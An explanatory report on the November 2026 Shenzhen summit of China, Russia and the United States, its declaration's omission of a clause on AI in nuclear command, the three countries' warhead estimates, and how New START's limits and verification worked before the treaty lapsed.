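# The November 2026 US–China–Russia talks on AI and nuclear weapons, and Trump's push for three-way arms control

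## Warheads, treaties and command systems in brief

On 19 November 2026 Xi Jinping, Vladimir Putin and Donald Trump met in Shenzhen, China, for the first three-way summit of China, Russia and the United States. The three countries own about nine in ten of the world's nuclear warheads. Trump has called since 2019 for three-way arms control, meaning agreed restraints on all three countries' weapons, and the last treaty capping American and Russian arsenals had expired in February. Before the meeting, sources told the *South China Morning Post* that the leaders were most likely to agree on artificial intelligence in nuclear command, the system through which a state detects an attack and orders the use of its weapons. The text they released (the "Shenzhen declaration") does not limit arsenals or mention AI. Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), the official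 Chinese publication of the text, has four short points, with two sentences on nuclear weapons. In them the leaders reaffirmed that a nuclear war must never be fought and undertook to hold a dialogue on nuclear risks, without giving a date.

How much that amounts to depends on what the three countries own and what states can promise each other about it.

### Weapons and how to count them

A warhead is the explosive device. A delivery vehicle is the missile or aircraft that carries it to the target. SIPRI, the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, defines strategic weapons by their purpose: they are meant for cities, bases, factories and other large targets, to damage an enemy's ability to wage war. Treaty negotiators have found it easier to go by the vehicle, and in their usage a strategic weapon is one that travels on an intercontinental ballistic missile, on a submarine-launched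 ballistic missile or on a heavy bomber. The United States has all three. Its submarines are the hardest part of the force to destroy, while bombers can fly forward in a crisis as a visible warning, as the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on strategic forces explains. (The Service is the research arm of the US Congress.)

Shorter-range nuclear weapons, which officials also call tactical or non-strategic, have no agreed definition. The Pentagon describes them as weapons for use on a battlefield. Russia has roughly 1,800 of them and the United States about 200, around half of those at air bases in Europe. Most of the Russian launchers can also fire conventional warheads, so counting launchers reveals little about the number of nuclear warheads. No past US–Russian agreement limited these weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nonstrategic Nuclear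 Weapons* (2022). China regards all its nuclear weapons as strategic, but the US military classes China's medium- and intermediate-range missiles as non-strategic, according to *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025), a running tally by the Federation of American Scientists. About 100 Chinese warheads, a sixth of the arsenal, belong to one such missile, the DF-26, which has a range of some 4,000 kilometres.

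Later arguments also depend on the distinction between deployed and stored warheads. A deployed warhead is on a missile or at a base with operational forces, such as a bomber base. A stored warhead is in a central depot, and crews would have to prepare and load it before use. Deployed and stored warheads together make up the military stockpile. Retired warheads awaiting dismantlement are not part of the stockpile, so published totals for the same country can differ by more than a thousand depending on whether they include them.

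Stored warheads can be "uploaded", or loaded onto missiles and bombers that have room for more, so they are not necessarily surplus. The United States has 400 land-based Minuteman III missiles, each with one warhead, but it keeps about 800 warheads for them. The missile originally carried three. Since the treaty lapsed, American experts have debated whether and when to upload warheads.

### The arsenals in January 2026

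The figures below come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook. They include Britain and France for scale.

| Country | Deployed | Stored | Stockpile | Retired | All warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
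| Britain | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |

China's stockpile is larger than those of Britain and France combined and about a sixth the size of the American one, but China has fewer deployed warheads than Britain. It has the most launchers for intercontinental missiles, with 475 against 400 in the United States and 324 in Russia, because it has dug hundreds of new silos, though it has not produced warheads for all of them. Any proposal for equal limits must first specify which of these three measures it would limit, and that choice largely determines who would have to give something up.

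The deployed figures for the United States and Russia are also higher than those their governments reported under New START, the 2010 treaty that expired in February 2026. Most of the difference comes from how bombers are counted. Kristensen and Korda count every weapon at American bomber bases, about 300 in all. Under the treaty, each deployed bomber counted as one warhead, even though a bomber could carry up to 20 weapons. The official American count in September 2022 was 1,420 warheads, with 1,377 on missiles and 43 attributed to bombers, under a cap of 1,550.

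Public warhead numbers are estimates, because nobody outside the governments has counted the weapons directly. Of the nine nuclear-armed states, only the United States, Britain and France have ever declared the size of their stockpiles, and all three have since become more secretive. Researchers compare evidence from budgets, parades, official statements, leaks and commercial satellite images. A country's stock of plutonium and highly enriched uranium limits how many warheads it can have, but SIPRI warns against dividing that stock by the amount a bomb needs, since designs vary and states hold material in reserve. Declarations under New START used to provide a firm basis for estimating US and Russian strategic warheads, but they are no longer available.

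Estimates of Russia's stockpile still differ by about 200 warheads, a modest gap, though not a small one compared with China's arsenal. Admiral Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress in March 2026 that Russia had about 4,600 warheads, of which 2,600 were strategic. Kristensen and Korda put the total at 4,400 but give almost the same strategic figure. The disagreement is therefore about shorter-range weapons, which no treaty ever required Russia to declare.

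Kristensen and colleagues' table *Chinese nuclear forces, 2026* (2026) lists the assumptions that add up to the estimate for China. Six submarines with twelve missiles each, at one warhead per missile, account for 72 warheads. Twenty-eight mobile DF-41 launchers at three warheads each account for another 84. Kristensen and colleagues assume that a third of the 300 DF-26 launchers have a nuclear mission, which adds 100 warheads; if half did, the total would rise by 50. The largest single assumption gives 150 warheads to the new silos for DF-31B missiles, about half the number the researchers expect them to receive eventually.

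*Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2026) assigns 150 warheads to the silos, although no outsider has seen a warhead there. The Pentagon says that China has more than 600 warheads, and Kristensen and Korda's team acknowledge that they could not reproduce that number from the visible forces without assigning as many as 160 to the silos. Their total of 620 is therefore partly fitted to the Pentagon's figure and cannot serve as an independent check on it. SIPRI and the Federation of American Scientists give the same total, but this is not further confirmation, since Kristensen and Korda write for both.

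The figure of 34 deployed Chinese warheads is even less certain. It rests on American reports that some mobile missile units may carry warheads during exercises, and on private remarks by US officials that submarines on patrol may be armed. Kristensen and colleagues have no confirmation that the submarines are armed. They also think it unlikely that Xi, who has purged the leaders of the missile force, would hand warheads to the military in normal times. They are still more confident about China than about Pakistan, India, Israel or North Korea.

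Forecasts of warhead numbers warrant more caution than counts of current stockpiles. In 1984 the US Defense Intelligence Agency projected that China could have more than 800 warheads by 1994. In 1999 it projected more than 460 by 2020, but the Pentagon's 2020 estimate was in the low 200s. The Pentagon now expects China to have more than 1,000 by 2030, which Kristensen and colleagues consider feasible if China fills enough of its silos.

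### Four kinds of agreement

Governments use the phrase "arms control" for very different commitments. It helps to sort them by what each requires a state to do.

A *verified limit* obliges a state to keep its weapons at or below a number and to let the other side check. New START limited each side to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads on 700 deployed missiles and bombers. To comply, the United States cut its deployed land-based missiles from 450 to 400, reduced the load of each to one warhead, and cut the missiles on each submarine from 24 to 20. In 2023 Russia stopped taking part in data exchanges and consultations but said it would stay within the limits. The United States then had to rely on Russia's word and on what US satellites and spies could find out. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control* (2026) records a similar assurance from Russian officials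 on 11 February 2026, six days after the treaty ended. That assurance includes numbers but does not oblige Russia to let the United States check them.

A *risk-reduction measure* obliges a state to act in ways that make accidental or mistaken war less likely, without limiting its arsenal. The oldest example is the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962. Other measures require a state to share data or to refrain from interfering with the other side's nuclear command systems. A state can easily tell whether a required notice has arrived, but it is much harder to check whether a rival has kept a promise to stay out of its computer networks.

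In a *declaration of intent*, governments state a principle or say what they intend to do or avoid. They don't commit to specific actions or provide a way to check compliance. One example is the sentence in the Shenzhen declaration that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought". A state could double its arsenal the next day without breaking that declaration, but such a statement can still have some value because other governments and the state's own officials can hold its leaders to it.

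A *dialogue* obliges a state to take part in talks. In 2021 the United States and Russia opened a Strategic Stability Dialogue. Strategic stability means that neither side gains by striking first or by racing to build more weapons. The United States wanted a future agreement to cover all Russian nuclear warheads, including shorter-range ones, while Russia also wanted to discuss missile defence, outer space and non-nuclear weapons. The dialogue ended in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, without producing any limits. The other nuclear sentence in the Shenzhen declaration is a promise to hold this kind of dialogue on reducing risks and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

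An agreement's legal status is separate from what it requires. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons legally binds all three countries, along with Britain and France, to "pursue negotiations in good faith" on ending the arms race and on nuclear disarmament, a passage quoted in Arms Control Today's *Trump, Xi, Putin Failing to Tackle the Nuclear Threat* (2026). That obligation is closer to a dialogue than to a limit. Risk-reduction measures can be treaties or political commitments, and the choice matters in Washington. When the Senate approved New START in 2010, it declared that further agreements to reduce arms may be made only by treaty. The Congressional Research Service notes that political commitments may need no Senate action, which gives a president who wants a quick agreement a reason to prefer them.

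### Nuclear command

Nuclear command runs from sensors to launch crews, and the American system is the best documented. Infrared satellites detect the heat of a rising missile within minutes of launch, and ground radars then track it. American practice requires warning from two independent sources that work on different physical principles, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) on nuclear command. The assessment goes to the president and military leaders, who can confer. Only the president can authorize the use of nuclear weapons; advisers may give counsel, but according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2024) they must then transmit and implement the order. Command posts on the ground and in the air send it to missile silos, submarines and bombers as emergency action messages. An intercontinental missile can arrive in under thirty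 minutes, so the steps from detection to order must take less time than that if the president is to respond before it lands. Cortino and Murphy (2026), in *The United States' Nuclear Command, Control, and Communications (NC3) Operations*, write that the system must always deliver a president's launch order and never let a weapon go off by accident or without that order. These requirements conflict, since every extra safeguard against a false launch can also delay or block a real order. Russia also relies on two kinds of sensor, and China appears to be building a comparable system; the Pentagon reports that Chinese satellites can detect an incoming missile within 90 seconds of launch and alert a command centre within three to four minutes. Kristensen and Korda assume that AI has so far mainly done support work in such systems, such as predicting when equipment will need maintenance.

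### Timeline

The dates follow the Congressional Research Service, Arms Control Today, Xinhua and Perry World House, a research centre at the University of Pennsylvania.

- **2010:** The United States and Russia conclude New START.
- **2019:** Trump first proposes three-way arms control with Russia and China.
- **2020:** US and Russian officials hold talks on arms control; China declines to join.
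- **2023:** Putin announces that Russia will suspend its participation in New START.
- **August 2025:** Trump and Putin hold a summit, which ends before they reach arms control on the agenda.
- **September 2025:** Putin offers to keep to the New START limits after the treaty expires if the United States does the same.
- **5 February 2026:** New START expires; Trump calls for a new treaty in its place.
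- **May 2026:** The review conference of the Non-Proliferation Treaty ends without an agreed document.
- **24 September 2026:** Trump and Xi hold a summit; the White House reports that Trump advocated three-way negotiations.
- **19 November 2026:** Xi, Putin and Trump issue the Shenzhen declaration.

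## The November 2026 talks and the Shenzhen declaration

Almost everything the public knew beforehand about an AI item on the agenda came from one newspaper article. On 11 November, eight days before the leaders met, four reporters at the *South China Morning Post*, a Hong Kong daily, wrote that officials from the three countries had spent several weeks trying to settle the agenda and protocol of a summit. Their headline mentioned only an attempt to agree an agenda. The next day the Russian site InoSMI published a translation under a bolder title, *Исторический договор* (2026), or "Historic Treaty", which sounds like news of a deal, although the reporters' sources had described something much looser.

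### The preparatory talks

The newspaper's unnamed sources said negotiators had largely dropped the war in Ukraine and the nuclear disarmament of the Korean peninsula from the agenda. They were looking for subjects on which Xi, Putin and Trump could agree, above all the role of AI in nuclear command. Working groups had discussed AI in critical weapons systems and a possible joint statement against nuclear war. One source described the AI item as safe, well-worn and easy to deliver, because it fitted existing policy. The result might be a commitment to control AI in nuclear arsenals, as part of a larger programme on global governance.

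Only one source described a Chinese offer to discuss transparency (what states disclose about their nuclear weapons) as a simpler alternative to full talks on strategic stability. The same source said Beijing wanted to steady its overall relations with Washington, and that it left out the two regional conflicts because it thought the United States should deal directly with Russia about Ukraine and with North Korea about Korea. The claim that Washington was pressing for three-way arms control does not depend on confidential sources, because Trump had been saying so publicly for weeks.

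Other outlets retold the story within hours. *媒体：中俄美试图就核领域使用AI问题达成协议* (2026), from the Chinese service of the Russian state agency Sputnik, and *‘AI핵무기’ 주요 의제로…미·중·러, APEC서 공동성명 조율 중* (Kim, 2026), from a South Korean daily, agree with the Russian translation on the main points. This gives some assurance that the translation is accurate on those points, but it is no evidence that the story is true, because all of these versions go back to the same few people.

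Heather Williams, a senior fellow at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, spoke to the reporters on the record and ranked the possibilities differently. She thought the easiest substantive result would be an agreement to notify each other of missile launches. She also thought the leaders might repeat that nobody can win a nuclear war, which they did, and she mentioned some understanding on human control of nuclear weapons as another possible outcome. The leaders announced neither a launch notification agreement nor the result the unnamed sources had considered easiest.

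### What officials said openly

Dmitry Peskov, Putin's spokesman, confirmed in the week of the article that preparations were under way and said the three governments were exchanging views on the agenda of a possible meeting, Sputnik reported. He had also said that Russia was ready to discuss nuclear disarmament but that China opposed putting it on the agenda, according to Kommersant's *SCMP узнала о переговорах Китая, России и США насчет ИИ* (2026). Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, had said that Trump planned to raise nuclear weapons with both of the other leaders.

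Trump called the subject "denuclearization". In October he said he would arrange a meeting about it, and on 8 November he said he would meet Xi and Putin together in China to discuss many questions, including nuclear disarmament. In diplomacy the word usually means that a country gives up all its nuclear weapons, which nobody expected of these three. Just before the summit, *Trump, Xi, and Putin’s nuclear moment* (2026), a commentary from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a Washington organization that works to reduce nuclear dangers, noted that it was unclear what the president meant.

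The White House did not make the subject of the talks much clearer. When it confirmed the meeting, it said the talks would focus on nuclear proliferation, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump-Xi-Putin trilateral meeting at APEC* (2026), a repost of an Al Jazeera explainer. Proliferation usually means the spread of nuclear weapons to more countries, and preventing it requires no change to the three largest arsenals. Two days later, Washington was saying that Trump would discuss nuclear disarmament, according to Tan's *APEC summit* (2026), a report for the Singaporean broadcaster CNA. China confirmed the talks at about the same time and said they would be of "groundbreaking significance".

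In their reported remarks, none of these officials named AI in nuclear command as a topic. They disagreed publicly about whether to discuss arsenals at all. No government had therefore publicly committed itself to settling the subject that confidential sources thought would be easiest to settle. That makes the subject easy to drop, since no leader would have to explain coming home without an agreement on it.

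### The meeting of 19 November

The leaders met at Kylin Villa, a lakeside state residence in Shenzhen, on the sidelines of the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit. Trump opened by saying that the three countries were in a unique position to discuss reducing the number of nuclear weapons and the risk of their use, though he had told Fox News that morning that deep cuts would be hard for him. Xi called the three countries the main victors of the Second World War. Yuri Ushakov, an aide to Putin, had similarly recalled their wartime alliance on 16 November. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) treats these references to the war as a way for Beijing and Moscow to bind themselves to Washington.

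Putin said that after the prepared statements, Xi moved the meeting to a free discussion that hardly anyone had expected. Ivanov's *Владимир Путин*, a transcript in the Russian newspaper *Zavtra*, gives Putin's answers at the press conference that followed. Putin said the leaders had reached "if not an agreement, then a mutual understanding" on several key matters. He listed reform of the United Nations, security in the broadest sense, the spread of weapons of mass destruction, freedom of navigation and the International Criminal Court.

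Other accounts list more topics. Kazakov (2026), in *Ответственность за ядерное оружие*, reported that Russian state television added nuclear disarmament, terrorism, energy and food supplies. The Arms Control Association, drawing on the Chinese summary of the meeting and Putin's comments, adds Ukraine, the Middle East and the Korean peninsula. The leaders thus discussed the two conflicts that negotiators had supposedly set aside. The *South China Morning Post*'s sources may still have been right, because they had said "largely" and neither conflict appears in the text that the leaders adopted.

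They also talked about AI. Putin told reporters that its development creates various opportunities and threats, and that "we spoke about this too" at the three-way meeting, according to *Путин рассказал, что обсуждалось на трехсторонней встрече в Шэньчжэне* (2026), a report in the Russian parliament's newspaper, Parlamentskaya Gazeta. He did not mention nuclear command. His remark is still the best evidence on the record that the leaders discussed AI, and it means the text they released can't be explained simply by the subject never having come up.

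### The text and its first three points

Each government published the declaration with its own country first, a routine courtesy between states. Xinhua's version lists China, then Russia, then the United States. The White House's *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) starts with Trump and ends with Xi, whom it calls "State Chairman" where the Chinese version has "President". The Kremlin's version lists Russia first and China second.

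The wording differs slightly more in the preamble. In Xinhua's English, the leaders "committed to maintaining strategic stability and international security". In the Russian text, quoted in RIA Novosti's *Россия, США и Китай приняли декларацию по итогам трехсторонних переговоров* (2026), they *expressed commitment* to doing so, which is a little weaker. The difference has little practical effect because neither version defines strategic stability or specifies anything a government must do to maintain it.

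In the opening point, the three countries, as permanent members of the Security Council, "committed to reform the U.N." so that it can respond better to global challenges. They did not specify a reform. Putin said afterwards that everyone accepts the need to adapt the organization to present-day realities, which leaves open who would gain or lose a seat, a vote or a veto.

In the next point, the three governments "plan to increase" their output and deliveries of refined petroleum products, which they present as a benefit to every country. The text contains no volumes or dates and does not mention Iran, although the American and Israeli war there was part of the background to the summit, as was Russia's war in Ukraine.

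Point three is the sharpest of the four. In it the leaders criticize an institution by name, and nothing in the nuclear point is as specific. They held that state consent, meaning that an international court may act only where the state concerned accepts its authority, and the immunity of state officials are "of paramount importance". They agreed that the International Criminal Court and similar bodies must not abuse their jurisdiction. More than three years earlier, the court had issued arrest warrants for Putin and other Russian officials over alleged war crimes in Ukraine, allegations that Moscow rejects. Putin told the press that the court makes political decisions instead of legal ones and that, on the whole, everyone at the table had agreed. Point three is the only passage in which a leader could claim a personal gain.

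### The nuclear point, word by word

The fourth point has two sentences and is 36 words long in English. In the first sentence, the leaders "reaffirmed" that nobody can win a nuclear war and that states must never fight one. Ronald Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev endorsed this formula in 1985. The leaders of China, Russia, the United States, Britain and France, the five nuclear powers recognized by the Non-Proliferation Treaty, affirmed it together on 3 January 2022. No government therefore had to change its position to repeat it. Williams had said so in advance, while adding that the phrase carries great weight among people who work on nuclear policy.

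The 2022 statement went much further than the Shenzhen one. In the White House's *Joint Statement of the Leaders of the Five Nuclear-Weapon States* (2022), the five states repeated earlier assurances that none of their weapons are targeted at each other or at any other state, said they meant to "prevent an arms race that would benefit none and endanger all", and restated the ultimate goal of a world without nuclear weapons. The 2026 text includes none of these commitments. The most telling omission is the one about an arms race. China had been enlarging its arsenal quickly since 2022, and the last treaty limiting the United States and Russia had expired, so a sentence against arms races would have raised the question of which states were engaged in one.

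Less than eight weeks after the 2022 statement, Russia launched its full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and Russian officials have since made nuclear threats in connection with the war, as the Nuclear Threat Initiative notes. The formula evidently does not stop a government from making such threats. No state has used a nuclear weapon in the war, but it is impossible to tell whether the statement is part of the reason. The Russian version is slightly different. Translated literally, it says that a nuclear war must never be "unleashed", which puts the stress on starting one.

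The other sentence, "The three countries will conduct a dialogue", is new. It has the firmest verb in the declaration; on petroleum, the same governments only "plan". Its subject has also changed from the heads of state to the countries, so the promise does not lapse when a leader leaves office. The sentence appears to mean a dialogue among all three, although the wording does not exclude separate talks between two of them. A standing three-way dialogue would be a departure from recent talks, which were bilateral. American and Russian officials met three times under Joe Biden in the Strategic Stability Dialogue, and the most recent Chinese–American meeting on nuclear arms control took place in November 2023.

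Its subject is narrow, covering risk reduction and preventing proliferation. Risk reduction does not address the size of arsenals, so a Chinese delegation could attend for years without discussing China's. Preventing proliferation concerns other countries' weapons, and it matches what the White House had said the talks would be about. Strategic stability, a broader heading that can include weapon numbers, missile defence and much else, appears only in the preamble. This wording suits Beijing if the *South China Morning Post*'s source was right that it wanted something simpler than full talks on strategic stability. It suits Trump less well, since he had said he was going to Shenzhen to talk about disarmament.

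The sentence also gives no date, venue or agenda. It does not specify whether ministers, ambassadors or generals will do the talking, how often they will meet, or whether they must report to anyone. Without a date, there is no point at which a government has broken its word, and a state that dislikes the idea can always say that preparations continue. An undertaking to send delegations to a named city by the end of March would have had no more substance, but everyone would have known by April whether the three governments had kept it.

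The two earlier dialogues show why such details matter. Washington broke off its talks with Moscow after the invasion of Ukraine. China chose not to follow up the November 2023 meeting, citing American arms transfers to Taiwan. In both cases one party stopped talking about nuclear weapons because of a dispute about something else, and nothing in the Shenzhen text prevents that from happening again. Governments can, however, talk without a declaration. Chinese and American officials met quietly several times in 2026, on the margins of larger gatherings, to discuss American allegations that China had resumed nuclear testing.

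Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders did not mention negotiations on a three-way arms reduction treaty, which China has consistently rejected. Peskov's earlier remarks had made this omission predictable.

### The missing AI clause

The absence of AI is harder to explain, because sources had presented it as the easy part. Reuters reported that Trump said separately that he and Xi agreed guardrails for AI were good. That remark falls well short of what the sources had described, because it leaves out Putin, concerns AI in general, and is Trump's account of a conversation, which doesn't commit China to anything in writing.

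No official explanation of the omission has come to light, so every reason that follows is an inference.

The most likely obstacle is Russian reluctance. The *South China Morning Post* reported that Russia is warier than China of formal limits on AI in nuclear command and has not openly backed the American and Chinese position that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. All three leaders had to agree to the declaration, so one reluctant government could block a clause. Trump reported agreement only with Xi, which fits this explanation. But Putin himself brought up AI after the meeting, and he also said that nobody would be forced to comply with the declaration. A loosely worded sentence about human control would therefore have restricted Russia very little, and if Russia vetoed even that, it did so more on principle than to preserve its practical freedom.

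The forecast may have been too hopeful from the start. The same newspaper had made a similar one three years before. In November 2023 Patrick, Magnier and Wang cited two unnamed sources who said Biden and Xi were "poised to pledge a ban" on AI in autonomous weapons and in the control of nuclear warheads. The sources were right that officials were working on the subject. Before the summit, Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund, an American think tank, told Breaking Defense on the record that the White House wanted to engage China on limiting AI in nuclear command. But the summit produced an agreement to hold talks rather than a ban, as the title of Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI risk and safety talks with China* (2023) indicates. According to the newspaper's 2026 article, the deal had collapsed at the last moment. When Biden and Xi returned to the question in Peru in 2024, their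 governments issued separate statements.

That history suggests that sources inside a working group can report what is under discussion and which items meet little resistance there, but may not be able to predict which items will survive the last round of drafting. People above the working group decide that, and their priorities may be quite different. In Shenzhen they evidently cared about the International Criminal Court, which does not appear in any of the forecasts.

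Another possibility is that negotiators deferred AI to the future dialogue, as diplomats often do with unfinished items. "Reducing nuclear risks" is broad enough to include AI, and the Nuclear Threat Initiative had treated AI as a risk-reduction matter when it recommended channels for senior officials to discuss it. But negotiators could have included AI explicitly by adding two words, and nobody involved has said that the dialogue will cover it.

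Or the subject may have become a matter for the United States and China alone. They had discussed it in September, when Trump and Xi talked about "superintelligence", the Trump administration's name for AI. The positions that the sources described as existing policy are also theirs. A bilateral understanding would not need Russian consent and would explain why Trump spoke of guardrails, but not why the working groups of all three countries had spent time on the question beforehand.

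The simplest explanation for AI's absence from the declaration is that the leaders agreed on a very short text that left out most of what they discussed. Freedom of navigation, terrorism, food supplies, Ukraine and Korea all came up in the talks, and none of them is in the declaration. This would explain the omission without any dispute over AI, but it is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI was the best prospect for agreement, because a short list should contain the easiest items. Either AI was harder to agree on than the sources believed, or none of the leaders wanted it much. Of these explanations, Russian reluctance combined with a preference for handling AI between Washington and Beijing fits the known remarks best, though a single official's account of the drafting could overturn it.

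### Verdicts and follow-up

Trump told NBC that the summit was a twelve on a scale of zero to ten. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, said that the leaders had told each other their strategic intentions in person and established a "new paradigm" for dealings among the three powers. Putin was more restrained. He called the meeting a page in the history of diplomacy, if only because nothing like it had happened before, and acknowledged that the declaration set no ambitious goals. But he defended it by arguing that some agreements, even ones that governments do not fully carry out, are better than none.

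Daryl Kimball, who directs the Arms Control Association, called the sentence on nuclear war "positive" but wanted action on disarmament to go with it. He objected to the lack of next steps, and the declaration contains none. Jonathan Eyal of the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank, thought the passage on courts was the most interesting part of the document and summed up the document's spirit as "the big powers dictate, the small powers suffer." He considered Putin a winner because the summit had given him credibility and ended his isolation, and thought Trump had gained a photo opportunity he did not need. Analysts who spoke to CNA for *What historic Xi-Trump-Putin trilateral summit signals for global diplomacy* (2026) thought all three leaders had gained politically.

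The harshest judgement came from Charles Schumer, the leader of the Senate Democrats, who called the summit "a historic embarrassment" and a betrayal of the United States. He was a political opponent speaking in a month when Trump's party had lost control of Congress, and he objected more to the leaders Trump met than to nuclear policy. His criticism still matters to nuclear policy because Trump hoped to use the summit to begin a treaty, which would need the consent of senators.

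Before the leaders met, the Nuclear Threat Initiative advised modest expectations and said that success should mean tangible next steps, not a grand bargain. Its list of productive outcomes included commitments by all three countries to keep meaningful human control over nuclear use, periodic reviews by each country of how AI might endanger its own nuclear systems, better crisis communications between Washington and Beijing, and a start to US–Chinese talks on advance notice of missile tests. The declaration contains none of these. The last item on the list was a shared commitment to dialogues on strategic stability, which the leaders partly met by promising a dialogue on a narrower subject. The organization had said that a commitment by leaders, together with "clear directives" to begin such talks, would be a significant outcome. The leaders made the commitment in Shenzhen but have not published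 any directives.

The next steps depend on officials from the three countries, who Wang said would maintain coordination at working level. That at least keeps open the channel they used to prepare the summit. Putin hoped the talks would continue, in this format or another, but when a reporter asked what would come next, he said only God knew. The Arms Control Association's account, in the December issue of its magazine, includes no date for the dialogue or names of participants.

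## How New START worked and what ended in February 2026

The dialogue promised in Shenzhen will have no agreed limits to start from. The *New START Treaty*, which Barack Obama and Dmitry Medvedev signed in Prague in April 2010, set three limits in Article II that lasted until 5 February 2026. The United States and Russia could each have at most 1,550 deployed strategic warheads, 700 deployed missiles and heavy bombers, and 800 launchers and heavy bombers in all, including those not in service. (A launcher is a silo, a submarine's launch tube, or the vehicle that carries and fires a mobile missile.) The treaty took effect in February 2011 and gave both sides seven years to reach these levels. Each could choose its own mix of forces within the limits.

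### What the treaty counted

The cap of 800 covered empty silos and tubes as well as loaded ones. Without it, a country could have kept hundreds of spare launchers and loaded them quickly, a danger specialists call "breakout". But the treaty didn't limit spare missiles or warheads in storage. It also didn't require anyone to destroy warheads, as the Federation of American Scientists pointed out when the text appeared. Warheads taken off missiles went into storage and no longer counted.

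New START counted each missile as the number of reentry vehicles it actually carried. A reentry vehicle is the cone that protects a warhead as it falls through the atmosphere. The 1991 START treaty had assumed that every missile of a given type carried the same number of warheads, usually the most its owner had tested. New START's method was more accurate, but two missiles that looked identical from outside could now count as one warhead and four, so someone had to look inside to check.

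The Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* explains why the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead. Neither country keeps nuclear weapons on its bombers from day to day, so inspectors counting the actual weapons would have found none. The negotiators still wanted bombers to add to each country's warhead total, so they agreed to count one per bomber.

Suppose a country has 100 land-based missiles with one warhead each, 50 submarine missiles with four each, and 20 bombers, with 16 weapons per bomber stored in bunkers at the air base. Its treaty total is 100 + 200 + 20 = 320, because each bomber counts as one warhead. The number of weapons it could use at short notice is 100 + 200 + 320 = 620, nearly twice as many.

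The real gap is smaller, because bombers make up less of the real forces. In its last declaration, for September 2022, Russia reported 1,549 warheads on 540 missiles and bombers. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Russian nuclear weapons, 2026* that about 1,796 are actually deployed, including some 200 at bomber bases. That leaves about 1,596 on missiles, 46 over the old cap even without bombers. They still write that Russia appears to remain below the limits, so their estimate is probably not precise enough to settle a difference of that size. After 2022 the US government also had trouble determining whether Russia was slightly over the cap.

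### What verification added to satellites

Satellite images show how many silos, submarines in port and bombers on a runway a country has, but not how many warheads are under a missile's nose cone. Most of the treaty's verification rules were meant to provide that missing information.

The two governments kept a database of the missiles, launchers and heavy bombers that the treaty covered. It listed the location of each and, for missiles and bombers, an identifier, usually the factory serial number. Every six months they updated the database and declared how many warheads they had on land-based missiles, on submarine missiles, and at each missile and submarine base. These declarations gave American analysts a baseline for judging other information.

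Between updates, each side had to notify the other of changes, including when a missile or bomber moved between declared sites or went in or out of service. Each also had to give at least 48 hours' notice before a new solid-fuel missile left the factory. If crews unloaded a Russian submarine's missiles for a long overhaul, Russia's deployed total fell by the number of warheads they carried, and the notice let Washington follow the change. By 2019 the two countries had exchanged 17,516 notices, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Despite Obfuscations, New START Data Shows Continued Value Of Treaty*.

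Each country could then send inspectors to check the other's declarations up to 18 times a year. Up to ten of these visits ("Type One") could be to bases with deployed weapons. Up to eight ("Type Two") could be to places such as storage depots, repair plants and test ranges, where inspectors checked spare missiles and confirmed that discarded ones were out of use. Each country used all 18 inspections in 2011, according to the State Department's *New START Treaty Implementation Update* (2012).

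On a Type One inspection of a missile base, the hosts first had to state the number of warheads on every missile there. The inspectors then chose one missile and counted its reentry vehicles. The hosts could cover the reentry vehicles to hide their design, as long as the inspectors could still count them. Because the hosts gave their figures before they knew which missile the inspectors would choose, any false figure risked being discovered.

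Ten missiles a year is a small sample of a force of several hundred. If one missile in ten had carried undeclared warheads, inspectors choosing ten at random would have had about a 65 percent chance of finding at least one (1 − 0.9¹⁰). If only one in a hundred had, the chance would have been about 10 percent. So inspections could deter large-scale cheating but would probably have missed a handful of extra warheads.

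Disputes went to the Bilateral Consultative Commission, a joint body that had to meet at least twice a year. Satellites could not help resolve these disputes, which were often about intentions and definitions. One long dispute was over American launchers that had been converted so they could no longer fire nuclear missiles. Russia complained that it could not verify that the conversions were irreversible, and the United States replied that the treaty did not require them to be. Russia's concern was reasonable, as Congress provided $62 million in July 2025 to reopen converted submarine tubes after 1 March 2026, less than a month after the treaty was due to end.

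The two sides could also exchange telemetry, the data a missile transmits during a test flight, for up to five launches a year, but they usually did so for one. None of the caps depended on this data, though each side learned something from it about what the other's missiles could do.

The State Department's *Report to Congress on Implementation of the New START Treaty* (2025) called the inspections and data "uniquely valuable" for judging whether Russia was within the warhead cap, but said they would not have removed all doubt. Satellites and other intelligence were still of some use without them. The same report says American analysts suspected that Russia had slightly exceeded the cap in 2024, a judgment they reached without any inspectors in Russia.

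### How it came apart

Inspections were the first part of the treaty to stop, when the United States and Russia agreed to halt them in 2020 because of the pandemic. In February 2021 the two governments extended the treaty by five years, the longest extension it allowed. By June 2022 the United States was ready to receive Russian inspectors again, according to the State Department (2023), but in August Russia refused an American visit. Russia postponed a meeting of the joint commission in November, and the United States formally found Russia in breach in January 2023, according to a fact sheet from the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

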